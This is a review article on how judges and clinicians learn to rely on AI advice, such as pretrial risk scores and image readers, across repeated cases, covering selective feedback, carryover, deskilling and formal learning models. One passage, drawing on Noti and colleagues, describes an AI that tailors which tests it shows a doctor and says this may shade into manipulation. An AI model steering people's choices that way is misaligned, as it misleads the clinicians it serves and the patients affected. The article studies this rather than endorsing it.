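# How judges and clinicians learn to rely on AI advice through repeated use, and what this means for evaluating it

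## What it means to rely on AI advice case after case

Many judges and clinicians now receive computer-generated recommendations, such as risk scores, alerts or suggested diagnoses, but still make the final decisions themselves. Researchers call this AI-assisted (or algorithm-assisted) decision-making, and have mostly studied whether people decide better with the advice than without it. But a judge or doctor receives this advice on hundreds of cases, and how they use it can change over time.

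Suppose a judge starts using a new risk score at bail hearings, the short hearings soon after an arrest where she decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. On the first morning, she looks up what the score means, still reads the police report, and decides much as she would have without the score. By the two-hundredth hearing, she may look at the score first and open the report only when something seems off. Or she may have stopped looking at the score because she remembers a man with the lowest possible score whom police rearrested within a week.

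A hypothetical radiologist reads breast scans with software that draws boxes around suspicious spots. On the first scan, he checks the box and then searches the rest of the image as he always has. Two hundred scans later, he may search less carefully outside the boxes. He may also have become better at noticing the kind of faint shadow that the software keeps marking. More generally, people's trust in an algorithm and familiarity with it can change a good deal between first use and later use, and so can the way they handle cases on which they get no advice (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*).

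### How the advice reaches the person

The simplest tools add up points. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which four US states and many counties use before trial, assigns points for nine facts about age, criminal record, current charge and past court attendance. It covers three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a fact sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the tool, lists the facts that count toward each outcome. A charge already pending at the time of arrest counts toward all three, while a missed court date from more than two years ago counts only toward failure to appear. Youth counts toward a new arrest, but toward a violent one only if the current charge is also violent. In the developer's formula sheet, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public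 Safety Assessment* (2016), facts more closely related to an outcome carry more points.

Most criminal risk tools are "AI" only in a loose sense. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that most of them rest on older statistical methods. The PSA's weights, for example, appear to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers to make the scores easy to add up. The only machine-learning tool they could find in use in this field belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board.

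*The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, describes how a pretrial officer looks up the defendant's records before the first hearing and fills in the form. The points become two scores from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A locally written table then turns the scores into suggested conditions of release. At the time of the paper's interviews, the table could also suggest detention, but its successor does not. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the assessment itself recommends neither release nor detention, so the same score can come with different advice in different counties. The judge typically also has the facts of the case, the defendant's ties to the community and perhaps arguments from both lawyers, and may depart from the suggestion, which is called an override.

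Clinicians receive AI advice in other forms, including alerts and image readings. Alert software monitors a patient's record and messages the doctor when an estimated risk passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients who are getting worse, but it also interrupts the doctor more often about patients who are fine. An image-reading system is usually a machine-learning model trained on past images with known answers. It marks a region or gives a probability, which the clinician may see before or after forming their own view. Wang and Baiocchi mention similar tools for radiologists and dermatologists, and others that check electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart or newborns' brain recordings for seizures.

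It can be hard to say whether a doctor followed a language model's advice. She types in a draft diagnosis and gets back several paragraphs, which might propose two alternatives and a missing blood test, and she can order the test and ignore the rest. Wang and Baiocchi limit their formal framework to tools that give one recommended decision and stay the same throughout a trial, though they think the same concepts apply more widely. Whether a tool stays the same matters outside trials too. The PSA uses a fixed, public point system, but a vendor can update an image reader overnight. What a radiologist learned over two hundred scans may then be about a version no longer in use.

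### Agreement and reliance

A judge's reliance on a tool is how often she switches to its recommendation when it differs from her own decision. This can be lower than her rate of agreement with the tool. Suppose her decisions match the recommendation in 85 hearings out of 100, but in 80 of those she would have decided the same way without it. In the other 20 of the 100 hearings, the recommendation differed from her own decision, and she switched in 5. Her reliance is therefore 5 out of 20, or 25%, although her agreement is 85%.

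Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, base their model of a judge on this second number, which they call responsiveness. It is a lower bound on agreement, because the judge agrees with the tool whenever she follows its advice and also whenever she would have reached the same decision on her own.

Court records are enough to count how often a judge agrees with AI advice, but measuring reliance also requires knowing what the judge would have decided alone. Experimenters usually find this out by asking for a decision, showing the advice, and then letting the person revise. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's own prior prediction in its set-up, partly because it is difficult to conceive of reliance without one. In bail hearings, the score is normally ready before the hearing starts,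 and nobody records what the judge would have decided without it.

Where the person's own decision is known, and the choice is a plain yes or no, there are four cases.

| The person alone | The AI | If the person follows the AI | If the person departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agreement, no reliance | A new mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Automation bias | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance; as a pattern, possibly algorithm aversion |
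| Wrong | Wrong | Agreement, no reliance | A lucky escape |

In the middle two rows, the person and the AI initially disagree, and the names there broadly follow *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). In the top and bottom rows, the advice only repeats what the person already thought, but not everyone leaves those rows out. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe a "traditional" way of scoring that counts following any wrong recommendation as over-reliance, which attributes to the AI even mistakes the person would have made unaided.

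Automation bias means following the AI when it is wrong and the person alone would have been right. Algorithm aversion means discounting an algorithm's advice by more than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. One rejected recommendation is not enough to establish aversion, because someone who turns down good advice from a tool that is usually wrong was just unlucky. Reliance is calibrated when the person follows the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A radiologist who gives way in nine disagreements out of ten, regardless of who is right, relies heavily on the software, but that reliance is not calibrated.

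A judge's decision is much harder to call right or wrong than a diagnosis that a biopsy can check. If one in ten defendants with a given score is arrested again, a judge who releases all ten has not obviously made a mistake by releasing that one. Judges may also weigh things other than the prediction, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note.

Reliance is different from trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A judge may have little trust in a score and still follow it because her court requires written reasons for every override. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. So a questionnaire that shows rising trust is weak evidence about what people do with the advice.

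### What can change with use

A person's beliefs about the AI can change with repeated use. A judge whom DeMichele and colleagues interviewed estimated that judges are right about 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. DeMichele and colleagues did not check these estimates, and the next few dozen cases could raise or lower them. In a clinic, the belief can be quite specific. A radiologist may notice that the software keeps marking harmless old scar tissue, and start to discount those marks while still taking the others seriously.

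Repeated use can also change what people know about the task itself, and they would keep that knowledge without the tool. Another judge in the same interviews found it "hard to wrap your head around" releasing someone charged with a serious burglary when the data pointed to low risk. If that judge comes to accept the low rating, the judge will have learned something about burglary defendants that also affects hearings where the score is missing. Similarly, the radiologist who has learned to see the faint shadow can look for it in scans the AI hasn't marked. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that guiding people to a few relevant features, such as a subset of diagnostic cues, can improve their judgement, and that an AI that explains its output might provide this guidance. Knowledge can also fade,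 or never form in the first place if, for example, a trainee always sees the AI's box before searching the image and so may not learn to search.

Repeated use can also change how much attention and effort people give to advice. DeMichele and colleagues describe how a new judge works slowly and deliberately, and how most of that work becomes quick intuition with experience. They hope a risk score can interrupt the intuition and make the judge think again. Perhaps it can at first, but a judge may make dozens of release decisions in one session, and glancing at the score can become automatic too. The clinical counterpart is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts as they pile up, especially false or repeated ones. A doctor who has closed forty false alarms may close the next one before reading it, even if she still thinks the alert is useful.

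These changes affect one another. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), a worker with limited time who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each task. It is still useful to distinguish the changes, because their consequences differ. If a judge's agreement with the score rises from 70% to 85%, she may trust the score more, her own judgment of cases may have moved closer to it, or she may have stopped reading the files. The shift in judgment would help her on days without the score, while not reading the files would do the most harm when the score is wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, leaves to future work the closely related question of whether people who get feedback would learn how reliable the AI is, learn how reliable they themselves are, or keep using their old rules of thumb.

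### What the decision-maker finds out afterwards

Learning from a case depends on finding out how it turned out, and a judge's or clinician's own decision often determines whether anyone can. If a judge releases a defendant, she can later learn whether he returned to court or was arrested again, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. Lending has the same problem, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) observes, because a bank sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and for the decision-maker it means selective feedback. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives pretrial release and the diagnosis of patients as examples. When a judge sets money bail, whether the outcome ever becomes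 visible can also depend on whether the defendant has the savings to pay, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains.

When and whether a radiologist finds out if he was right depends largely on whether he orders a biopsy. If he does, a pathologist looks at the tissue and there is usually an answer within days or a couple of weeks. If he does not, the answer may come with the next routine scan, a year or more later, or when the patient develops symptoms, or never. Judges get feedback slowly, if they get it at all. A missed court date is known on the day, but that may be weeks after the hearing. A new arrest can happen at any point until the case closes, and by then a different judge may have the file. Berger and colleagues point out that accurate, timely feedback makes learning easier and that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs it. By that standard,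 radiologists get good feedback from biopsies, but most of the other feedback that they and judges receive is poor.

Now suppose both people simply follow their tools. The judge releases the low scores and detains the high ones, so the only mistakes she can ever observe are low-scoring defendants who go wrong. The radiologist sends the marked spots for biopsy and leaves the rest, so the mistakes he hears about soon are harmless spots that the software marked. She sees the missed risks and he sees the false alarms. Two equally accurate tools could therefore end up with opposite reputations, hers for being too lenient and his for crying wolf, just because of which errors come back. To see the other kind, she would have to release some people against the score, and he would have to biopsy some spots the software had passed over. (What a perfectly rational person could learn under these conditions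 is a question for formal models.)

### Carryover from one case to the next

Advice on one case can therefore affect the decision on a later one. This is called carryover or, in statistics, interference between cases. It has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary drug trial, where a pill given to one patient normally does nothing to another. With AI advice, as Wang and Baiocchi stress, the advice goes to the doctor while the outcome is the patient's, and the same doctor then treats the next patient.

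Suppose a court shows a judge the risk score on every second case. Raji and Liu suggest several ways in which her decision in one case could depend on what she was shown in others. Because people like to decide consistently, she may ignore a score she sees only half the time, though she might have used it if she had seen it every time. Or she may estimate the score in the cases where it is hidden and decide accordingly. If many defendants are scored as high risk, she may run out of capacity to act on the warnings and respond less to each new one. And if she learns that earlier scores were wrong, she may discount the next one even if it is right.

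Carryover also affects cases with no advice. If the radiologist's software is down one morning, his unaided readings may differ from those of an equally experienced colleague who has never used the software. He may do better because he has learned from it what to look for, or worse because he is out of practice at searching a whole image. The second possibility is what people mean when they worry about deskilling.

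## Models of what a decision-maker can learn from repeated advice

A judge who uses a risk score for years can learn how reliable it is, and she can also get better at bail decisions in general. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of both kinds of learning. The people in these models remember every case and follow fixed rules, which real judges and doctors do not, so the models can't show how anyone actually learns. But they can show when the feedback in a courtroom or clinic would stop even a very careful person from learning. (Raji and Liu's model of a responsive judge has a different purpose, the study of bias in trials.)

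### Learning how good the AI is

In this example with made-up numbers, a judge receives a tool that flags some defendants as high risk. A flag is right if the defendant would miss court or commit a new offence if released. The judge has heard both that the flags are right 80% of the time and that they are right 60% of the time. She considers the two figures equally likely, so her belief in the 80% figure is 0.50.

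She revises this belief using Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of the 80% figure by how much more likely each outcome is under that figure than under the 60% figure. If she releases a flagged defendant and he fails, she multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. If he does not fail, she multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. After ten releases and eight failures, the odds are (4/3)⁸ × (1/2)², about 2.5 to 1, and her belief is about 0.71. If she detains every flagged defendant instead, she sees no outcomes, so her belief stays at 0.50 no matter how many she detains.

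Even the ten releases are fairly weak evidence, because with seven failures instead of eight, her belief would be 0.48, slightly below her starting belief.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study what happens when the decision-maker's belief about the AI also determines which outcomes she gets to see. Their running example is a doctor who decides on biopsies. In each round:

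1. A patient arrives who either needs a biopsy or does not. The doctor knows the base rate, meaning the share of patients who need one.
2. The doctor forms her own yes-or-no impression, and the AI gives a yes or no too. The doctor knows her own accuracy. She does not know whether the AI is better or worse than she is, but she has a belief about it.
3. She combines the two opinions, weighting the AI's by that belief, into a probability that the patient needs the biopsy. She orders it if the probability reaches a fixed threshold, which reflects how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.
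4. If she orders the biopsy, she finds out whether the AI was right and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. If she does not, her belief stays the same.

When the doctor and the AI agree, she does what both suggest. When they disagree, she follows her own judgment or the AI's, whichever she is confident is better. If she is unsure which is better, she may order a biopsy only when both favor it, or when either does, depending on the threshold for ordering one.

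A doctor who trusts the AI biopsies exactly the patients it flags. She sees its correct flags and its false alarms, but never the cancers it missed. A doctor who distrusts the AI biopsies the patients she herself suspects, and can compare the results with whatever the AI advised, yes or no. Oddly, the distrustful doctor gets the better evidence about the AI. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that, as long as she goes by her own impressions, her belief moves towards the truth on average. When she follows the AI, the average movement per patient, measured in the logarithm of the odds that the AI is better, is

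$$p\,\alpha \log\frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_W} + (1-p)(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta_B}{1-\beta_W}$$

*p* is the base rate, α is the AI's sensitivity (the share of patients needing a biopsy whom it flags) and β is its specificity (the share of the others whom it clears). The subscripts B and W mark the better and the worse AI, and letters without a subscript describe the AI she actually has. The first term, from correct flags, is positive, and the second, from false alarms, is negative. When few patients need a biopsy, false alarms outweigh correct flags and her belief falls, even if the AI is the better one. Her belief rises when most patients need one, even if the AI is the worse one, because correct flags then outweigh false alarms.

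The sum is zero at a base rate of *p*<sub>B</sub> for the better AI and at a higher base rate, *p*<sub>W</sub>, for the worse AI. The doctor's eventual belief depends on where the actual base rate lies relative to these two.

| Base rate | If the AI is better than the doctor | If the AI is worse than the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Up to *p*<sub>B</sub> | She hesitates forever | She finds out |
| Between *p*<sub>B</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> | She finds out | She finds out |
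| Above *p*<sub>W</sub> | She finds out | She may become certain that it is better |

This example of endless hesitation uses invented numbers. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for the better AI, 70% for the worse AI, and 80% for the doctor. Then *p*<sub>B</sub> is about 33% and *p*<sub>W</sub> about 65%. Suppose also that 20 in 100 patients need a biopsy, that the doctor orders one whenever the probability that a patient needs it is at least 20%, and that she has the better AI and trusts it.

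Out of 100 patients, the AI correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 8. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the AI is better by 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and each false alarm divides them by three. The 18 correct flags raise the odds about 92-fold, but the 8 false alarms cut them by a factor of 6,561. Overall, the odds fall about 70-fold, and the clinician stops trusting the AI. She then orders biopsies based on her own impressions, about 32 per 100 patients, and sees that the AI was right on about 29 of them. This raises the odds about 40-fold per 100 patients, so she starts to trust the AI again, until more false alarms lead her back to overruling it. The cycle repeats, and she never gives up on the AI for good.

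The other failure is easier to picture at a bail hearing, where the judge sees the outcome only when she releases someone, so releasing a defendant corresponds to ordering a biopsy. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants would return to court without trouble, and the judge releases anyone whose chance of doing so is at least 80%. She has the worse tool, with the same 70% accuracy as before, but she trusts it. It suggests release for 56 of the 80 and for 6 of the other 20. She sees 62 releases, of which 56, or 90%, go well, and concludes that the tool is excellent. Her own judgement would have produced 68 releases, 64 of them good. She never learns that 24 of the defendants she detained on the tool's advice would have come back. If she had started out sceptical, or if the tool had made a few bad mistakes early on, she might have found out that it was the worse one.

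The base rate can therefore make a tool seem reliable or unreliable regardless of its quality. A good image reader looks unreliable when the condition is rare, and a poor release tool looks reliable when most people would do well anyway. The exact thresholds depend on the tools' accuracies, and real values could be far from those in the illustration.

### Would a perfectly rational person make these mistakes?

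The doctor in this model updates only on the cases she verified, which *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls "verification bias". The other cases also contain information. In the illustration, the better AI leaves 74 patients in 100 unflagged, while the worse one leaves only 62 because it raises more false alarms. Each unflagged patient is therefore slight evidence that the AI is the better one, and multiplies the odds of this by 0.74/0.62, or about 1.19. Over 74 patients, this evidence easily outweighs the false alarms.

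De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who also updates on unverified cases, using both the AI's answer and her own impression, ends up with the right belief whichever AI she has. In the illustration, giving those cases about a third of their full weight would be enough for her to recognise the better AI. The mistakes therefore come from selective feedback combined with a habit of ignoring unverified cases.

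To learn this way, the doctor must know the base rate, her own accuracy, and the accuracy of each kind of AI she might have. If a new referral policy sends her healthier patients, the AI will flag fewer of them, and she may take that as a sign that the AI is good. In some cases, unverified decisions contain no information about the AI. The judge with the 80% and 60% figures is an example, provided the tool would flag the same people whichever figure is correct. She learns nothing about the tool by detaining them, however rational she is.

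ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, a summary from the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, stresses that overruling a better AI need not come from mistrust. Someone who watched the hesitating doctor do this year after year would probably still diagnose algorithm aversion. A record of overrides alone can't show whether aversion or the skewed evidence is the cause, since both would produce much the same decisions.

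The model can also include actual mistrust, whose effect depends on its form. If the doctor simply leans towards her own opinion, the conditions in the table stay the same, within limits. The results change if she overreacts to the AI's mistakes, which De Véricourt and Gurkan model by having her count each mistake as more than one. In the illustration with a 20% base rate, a doctor who counts each mistake slightly more than twice becomes permanently certain that the better AI is worse. The same overreaction would protect her from a bad AI, because a run of lucky successes would no longer persuade her to trust it. Whether it is sensible to be hard on mistakes therefore depends on how many bad tools are in use.

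### Why not experiment?

The doctor is assumed to do what seems best for each patient and never to order a biopsy just to check on the AI, so what she learns about it is a by-product of those decisions. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* justifies this assumption by the high stakes of the decision. The assumption matters a lot in the model, because even a few biopsies chosen at random would give her a fair sample of the AI's successes and failures if she judged it by those alone.

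The judge from the start of the section shows the harm the assumption can do. Suppose she detains anyone whose chance of failure is above 65%. If she thinks the failure rate among flagged defendants is equally likely to be 80% or 60%, she puts each one's chance of failure at 70% and detains them all. If the true rate is 60%, all those detentions are mistakes by her own standard, and she will never find out because she never releases a flagged defendant.

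Releasing thirty flagged defendants would typically leave her about 95% confident one way or the other about the tool's accuracy. By her own standard, each release looks worse than detention by 0.70 minus 0.65, or 0.05 of a failure, so thirty releases add up to a loss of 1.5 failures. If the tool turns out to be right only 60% of the time, she can release later flagged defendants and gain 0.05 of a failure on each. There is an even chance of this, so her expected gain is 0.025 of a failure per defendant, which would make up for the loss after about sixty more flagged defendants. A busy judge may see that many within months.

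The people harmed by the experiment are not the people who benefit, so refusing to experiment may not be the mistake it seems. Of the thirty defendants, the judge expects 21 to miss court or commit a new offence, and some of those offences will have victims. In the clinic, a doctor who believes that a patient doesn't need a biopsy would be putting a needle into him for the sake of later patients. Doctors owe their care to the patient at hand, which is why medical research normally requires consent and ethical review. A judge is likewise supposed to decide each case on its merits, and would find it hard to explain why she released one defendant and detained another just like him.

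The ethical argument is weaker for bail than for biopsies, though. A judge experiments by releasing people, and if she doesn't experiment, she may keep people in jail who should not be there. Their loss is easy to overlook because nothing reveals it.

Decision-makers can also learn without acting against their best judgement. In borderline cases, release and detention seem about equally good, so varying the decision does little harm. A judge can look at how flagged defendants fared in a more lenient colleague's courtroom. A hospital can trace patients who had no biopsy and record who later developed cancer. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that if the doctor could see whether the AI was right about every patient, her belief would again end up at the truth. The assumption that nobody experiments or follows up therefore fits a lone doctor or judge quite well, but it fits hospitals and court systems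 less well because they can collect outcomes that no single decision-maker sees.

### Learning the task from the AI

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows her own accuracy from the start and learns only about the AI. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a decision-maker who gets better at the task itself. The AI chooses which information she sees but doesn't recommend a decision. For instance, a doctor estimating the risk of a bacterial infection can order only some of the possible tests, and the AI picks them. Similarly, an AI might show a judge at a bail hearing which parts of a defendant's record to look at closely.

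In the model, the true risk is a weighted sum of the test results. The doctor has her own beliefs about the weights, some of them wrong. If she doesn't see a test, she assumes an average result. Test results are independent of one another and share a common scale. When the doctor's starting point for an average patient is right, her expected squared error is

$$\sum_{\text{tests hidden}} a_i^2 + \sum_{\text{tests shown}} (a_i - h_i)^2$$

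where *a* is the true weight of a test and *h* the doctor's belief about it. Hiding an informative test costs accuracy because she has to do without it, but showing it also costs accuracy if she misreads it. A test helps her immediately only if her belief lies between zero and twice the true weight. Beyond that, she overreacts so much that she would do better without the result.

Noti and colleagues work through an example with three tests.

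| Test | True weight | Doctor's belief | Error if hidden | Error if shown for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor greatly overrates it. An AI that ignored her beliefs and showed her all three tests because each is useful would raise her error from 0.14, with no tests, to 0.2525. For a single patient, the best choice is to show only tests 2 and 3, which lowers her error to 0.0925.

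Now suppose she sees many patients, and one look at a test is enough to correct her belief about it. If the AI shows all three tests, she makes an error of 0.2525 on the first patient and none afterwards. If it shows only tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on every later one, because she never learns to read test 1. Her total error with tests 2 and 3 is 0.1825 after two patients and 0.2725 after three. Showing all three tests therefore leads to less total error if she sees at least three patients.

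Whether an AI should teach then depends on how much its designer cares about later patients. Noti and colleagues call this patience and represent it as a number between 0 and 1. With a patience of 0.9, an error on the next patient counts 90% as much as one on this patient, and an error on the patient after that counts 81% as much. Patience can also represent the chance that the doctor will use the AI for another patient. In the example, teaching is worthwhile if patience is above 0.64, which corresponds to the doctor using the AI for about three patients on average.

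If the doctor learns more slowly, the designer must be more patient for teaching to be worthwhile. If each look at test 1 removed only a tenth of the doctor's remaining misjudgement, patience would have to exceed about 0.90, which corresponds to an expected run of about ten patients. With equal weight on every patient, teaching would be better overall from the fourteenth patient on. An emergency doctor who uses the AI once should get the tests she already understands, while a trainee with years of practice ahead should usually get the informative ones, even though her first patients will be worse off. This is the same trade-off between present and future patients that made experimenting hard to defend, but here a designer makes it for the doctor in advance.

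Noti and colleagues prove that in this model some fixed set of tests, shown to the doctor from the first patient to the last, is always among the AI's best choices. The AI therefore gains nothing by beginning with easy tests and moving on to harder ones later. The doctor learns a test only by seeing it, so practising on easy tests doesn't make a hard one easier to learn. If the hard test is worth learning at all, she may as well start with the first patient. This assumes that she learns each test separately, but a real trainee may well understand a difficult test better after learning a simpler one.

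An AI that fits its information to what a doctor already understands can also keep her from learning more. Noti and colleagues give the example of an AI that recommends a familiar throat culture instead of a more precise blood test because the doctor can't yet interpret the blood test. They say it is hard to tell whether this is simplification or manipulation, and think the practice would be undesirable if it led doctors to order costly or invasive tests that told them less. The doctor would probably see only that the AI keeps suggesting throat cultures, and might conclude that they are the better test.

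In this model, the doctor learns from a test just by seeing it, whether or not she thinks about it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) instead makes learning depend on effort. It proposes that, with the same correct feedback, the AI's perceived reliability affects what people retain only by changing how often they check its answers. People have good reason to copy an AI that is always right, so it may teach them less than one they know to be fallible, even if a correct explanation follows every answer. If this is right, a doctor who has come to trust her AI completely might see an informative test on every patient and learn little. But the theory also implies that an accurate AI need not have this effect if something else, such as a required second reading, makes her check its answers, since a genuine check should teach her equally well whatever prompted it.

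### When the tests, or the person and the AI, overlap

Real test results are rarely independent. A patient with pneumonia is likely to have both an abnormal chest X-ray and low blood oxygen, so someone who sees the X-ray can partly guess the oxygen reading. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) extends Noti and colleagues' model to correlated results, where the advice to stick with one set of tests no longer holds.

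In Guan and colleagues' model, a doctor infers the likely result of a test she can't see from the tests she does see, rather than assuming an average result, and applies her own weight to it. If the AI always recommends X-rays and blood cultures, she never learns how much oxygen matters, but she still infers it from the X-ray and keeps giving it the wrong weight. Guan and colleagues prove that the best fixed set of tests can then be worse than the best varied sequence by an arbitrarily large factor, if the designer is patient enough. The best approach is to vary the tests at first, so that the doctor learns the weights, and then settle on one set.

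The simplest case has two equally important tests, of which the doctor can see only one per patient. She starts out thinking that neither matters, and learns a test's true weight after seeing it once. If the AI always shows her test 1, she never learns the weight of test 2, so she can't use what test 1 reveals about it. If the AI switches to test 2 once, she predicts worse for that patient, because she doesn't yet know what test 2 means, but better for every later patient. Guan and colleagues' formula implies that switching is worthwhile if the correlation between the tests exceeds 0.1 with a patience of 0.99, or about 0.32 with a patience of 0.9. Since even a weak correlation can be enough, the fixed sets of the original model look like a special case. However, finding the best sequence is computationally hard in general, and Guan and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic data, not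 on doctors.

The facts in a defendant's record also overlap. For example, someone with several old convictions has had more court dates to miss. A judge whose AI only pointed her to the convictions would probably use them to draw conclusions about the defendant's reliability, and would have had no practice in judging how much past attendance matters.

The decision-maker and the AI can also draw on the same evidence. A judge and a risk score may both rely on a defendant's criminal record, and if she treats the score as new evidence, she counts the record twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. Suppose one defendant in five fails, so the odds of failure are 1 to 4, and a certain kind of record triples those odds. After reading the record, the judge should put the odds at 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. The tool uses the same record and gives an equally strong warning. If she triples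 the odds again, she gets 9 to 4, or 69%, although she has learned nothing new.

With complete feedback, she could discover the error, because only 43% of such defendants would fail. But if she detains everyone whose risk she puts above 65%, she will detain them all, so double-counting can prevent the feedback that would correct it. It also makes it harder for a doctor to judge the AI from unverified cases, as she does in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. In that model, the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, so agreement between them is good evidence. If both learned from the same textbook images, they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

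### Learning when to follow the AI

Many AI tools give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the person using them also has some level of confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines how hard it is to learn the best decision for each combination of AI probability and human confidence. It measures this difficulty by regret, which is how much worse a person does in total than someone who knew the best rule from the beginning.

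A judge might distinguish five levels of her own confidence that a defendant will fail, while the tool gives any whole percentage from 1 to 100. That makes 500 combinations. If the combinations are unrelated, she has to learn about each separately. Any learner's worst-case regret then grows at least in proportion to the square root of the product of 500 and the number of cases.

The task is much easier if her confidence and the AI's are aligned, meaning that whenever both are at least as confident that one group of defendants will fail as that another will, the first group does fail at least as often. She then needs only one cut-off on the AI's percentage for each of her five confidence levels. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a learning method whose regret grows as √(5T), apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of cases. The regret no longer depends on how finely the AI divides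 its percentages.

An AI's percentages can be accurate without being aligned. Suppose an AI reports high risk for everyone with an open warrant, and the judge knows that many warrants in her county are clerical errors. Among defendants who mildly worry her, those with higher percentages might then pose less risk on average, because most of their warrants are clerical errors. A judge who sensibly puts more trust in higher percentages would not arrive at the best rule, even if the percentages were right on average over all defendants.

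Perfect alignment is a strong condition. Using data from two studies in which people made simple decisions with AI advice, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that a learning algorithm that assumes perfect alignment can still do better than one that assumes nothing, as long as a weaker form of alignment holds. Experiments would need to test whether people learn such cut-offs themselves, and how quickly.

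### Which models need the true answer

These models make quite different demands on feedback.

| Model | What the person learns | When the person sees the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| De Véricourt and Gurkan | Whether the AI is better than they are | Only after acting, for example after a biopsy |
| Noti and colleagues | How much each test matters | Left open; beliefs improve each time a test appears |
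| Guan and colleagues | How much each of several correlated tests matters | After every case |
| Corvelo Benz and colleagues | When to follow the AI's probability | After every case, whatever the decision |

After some medical decisions, the doctor always learns the right answer. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who start a patient on antibiotics while a laboratory is still testing the bacteria for resistance. The result arrives whether or not the doctor chose the right drug. The researchers acknowledge that other tasks do not work like this. Cancer screening and bail decisions, for example, provide only selective feedback.

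People can learn the wrong thing because the missing answers aren't missing at random. If they were, learning would only be slower. Suppose a judge wants to know how much an old missed court date matters. Half of the defendants with a missed date have a steady job and fail 20% of the time. The other half have no job and fail 60% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 40%. But the judge releases only those with a job, so she sees a rate of 20%. She releases all defendants without a missed date, and they fail 15% of the time. The true difference is 25 percentage points, but she sees a difference of 5. If she relies on what she sees, she will conclude that missed court dates hardly matter, and more cases of the same kind will only make her more certain. Guan and colleagues' doctor can't make this mistake, because every look at a test brings her closer to its true weight.

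Seeing only some outcomes would also distort the cut-offs in Corvelo Benz and colleagues' model. A judge who detains everyone above a certain risk percentage sees outcomes only for those below it. If her cut-off is too high, some defendants she should have detained will not come back to court, and she can lower it. If it is too low, she will detain people who would have come back, and she will never see a reason to raise it. A doctor deciding whether to order biopsies has the opposite problem. She will soon find out if she orders too many, but she may not if she orders too few.

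## Controlled experiments on how reliance changes with experience

The people in these models follow fixed rules, so experiments are needed to find out how real people learn. In a typical experiment, participants make a series of similar judgements with an algorithm's help, usually for small payments. The experimenters control how good the advice is and what feedback participants get, which is hardly possible in a court or hospital.

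### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Since the 1950s, psychologists have repeatedly found that simple statistical formulas predict better than experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on predicting people's health and behaviour, in which formulas did about 10% better on average. Many people still preferred a human forecaster, and there was little evidence on why. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that seeing the formula make mistakes was part of the reason.

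In their first experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They received eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how that student had ranked in the class. The researchers' statistical model predicted the ranking from the same facts. Some participants made 15 practice predictions and after each one saw their own answer, the model's answer and the true ranking. Others saw only their own results or only the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true ranking earned $1.

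In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, which had 2,367 participants in total, the model outperformed people. Yet participants who had seen the model make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. In one experiment the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so attachment to one's own opinion can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

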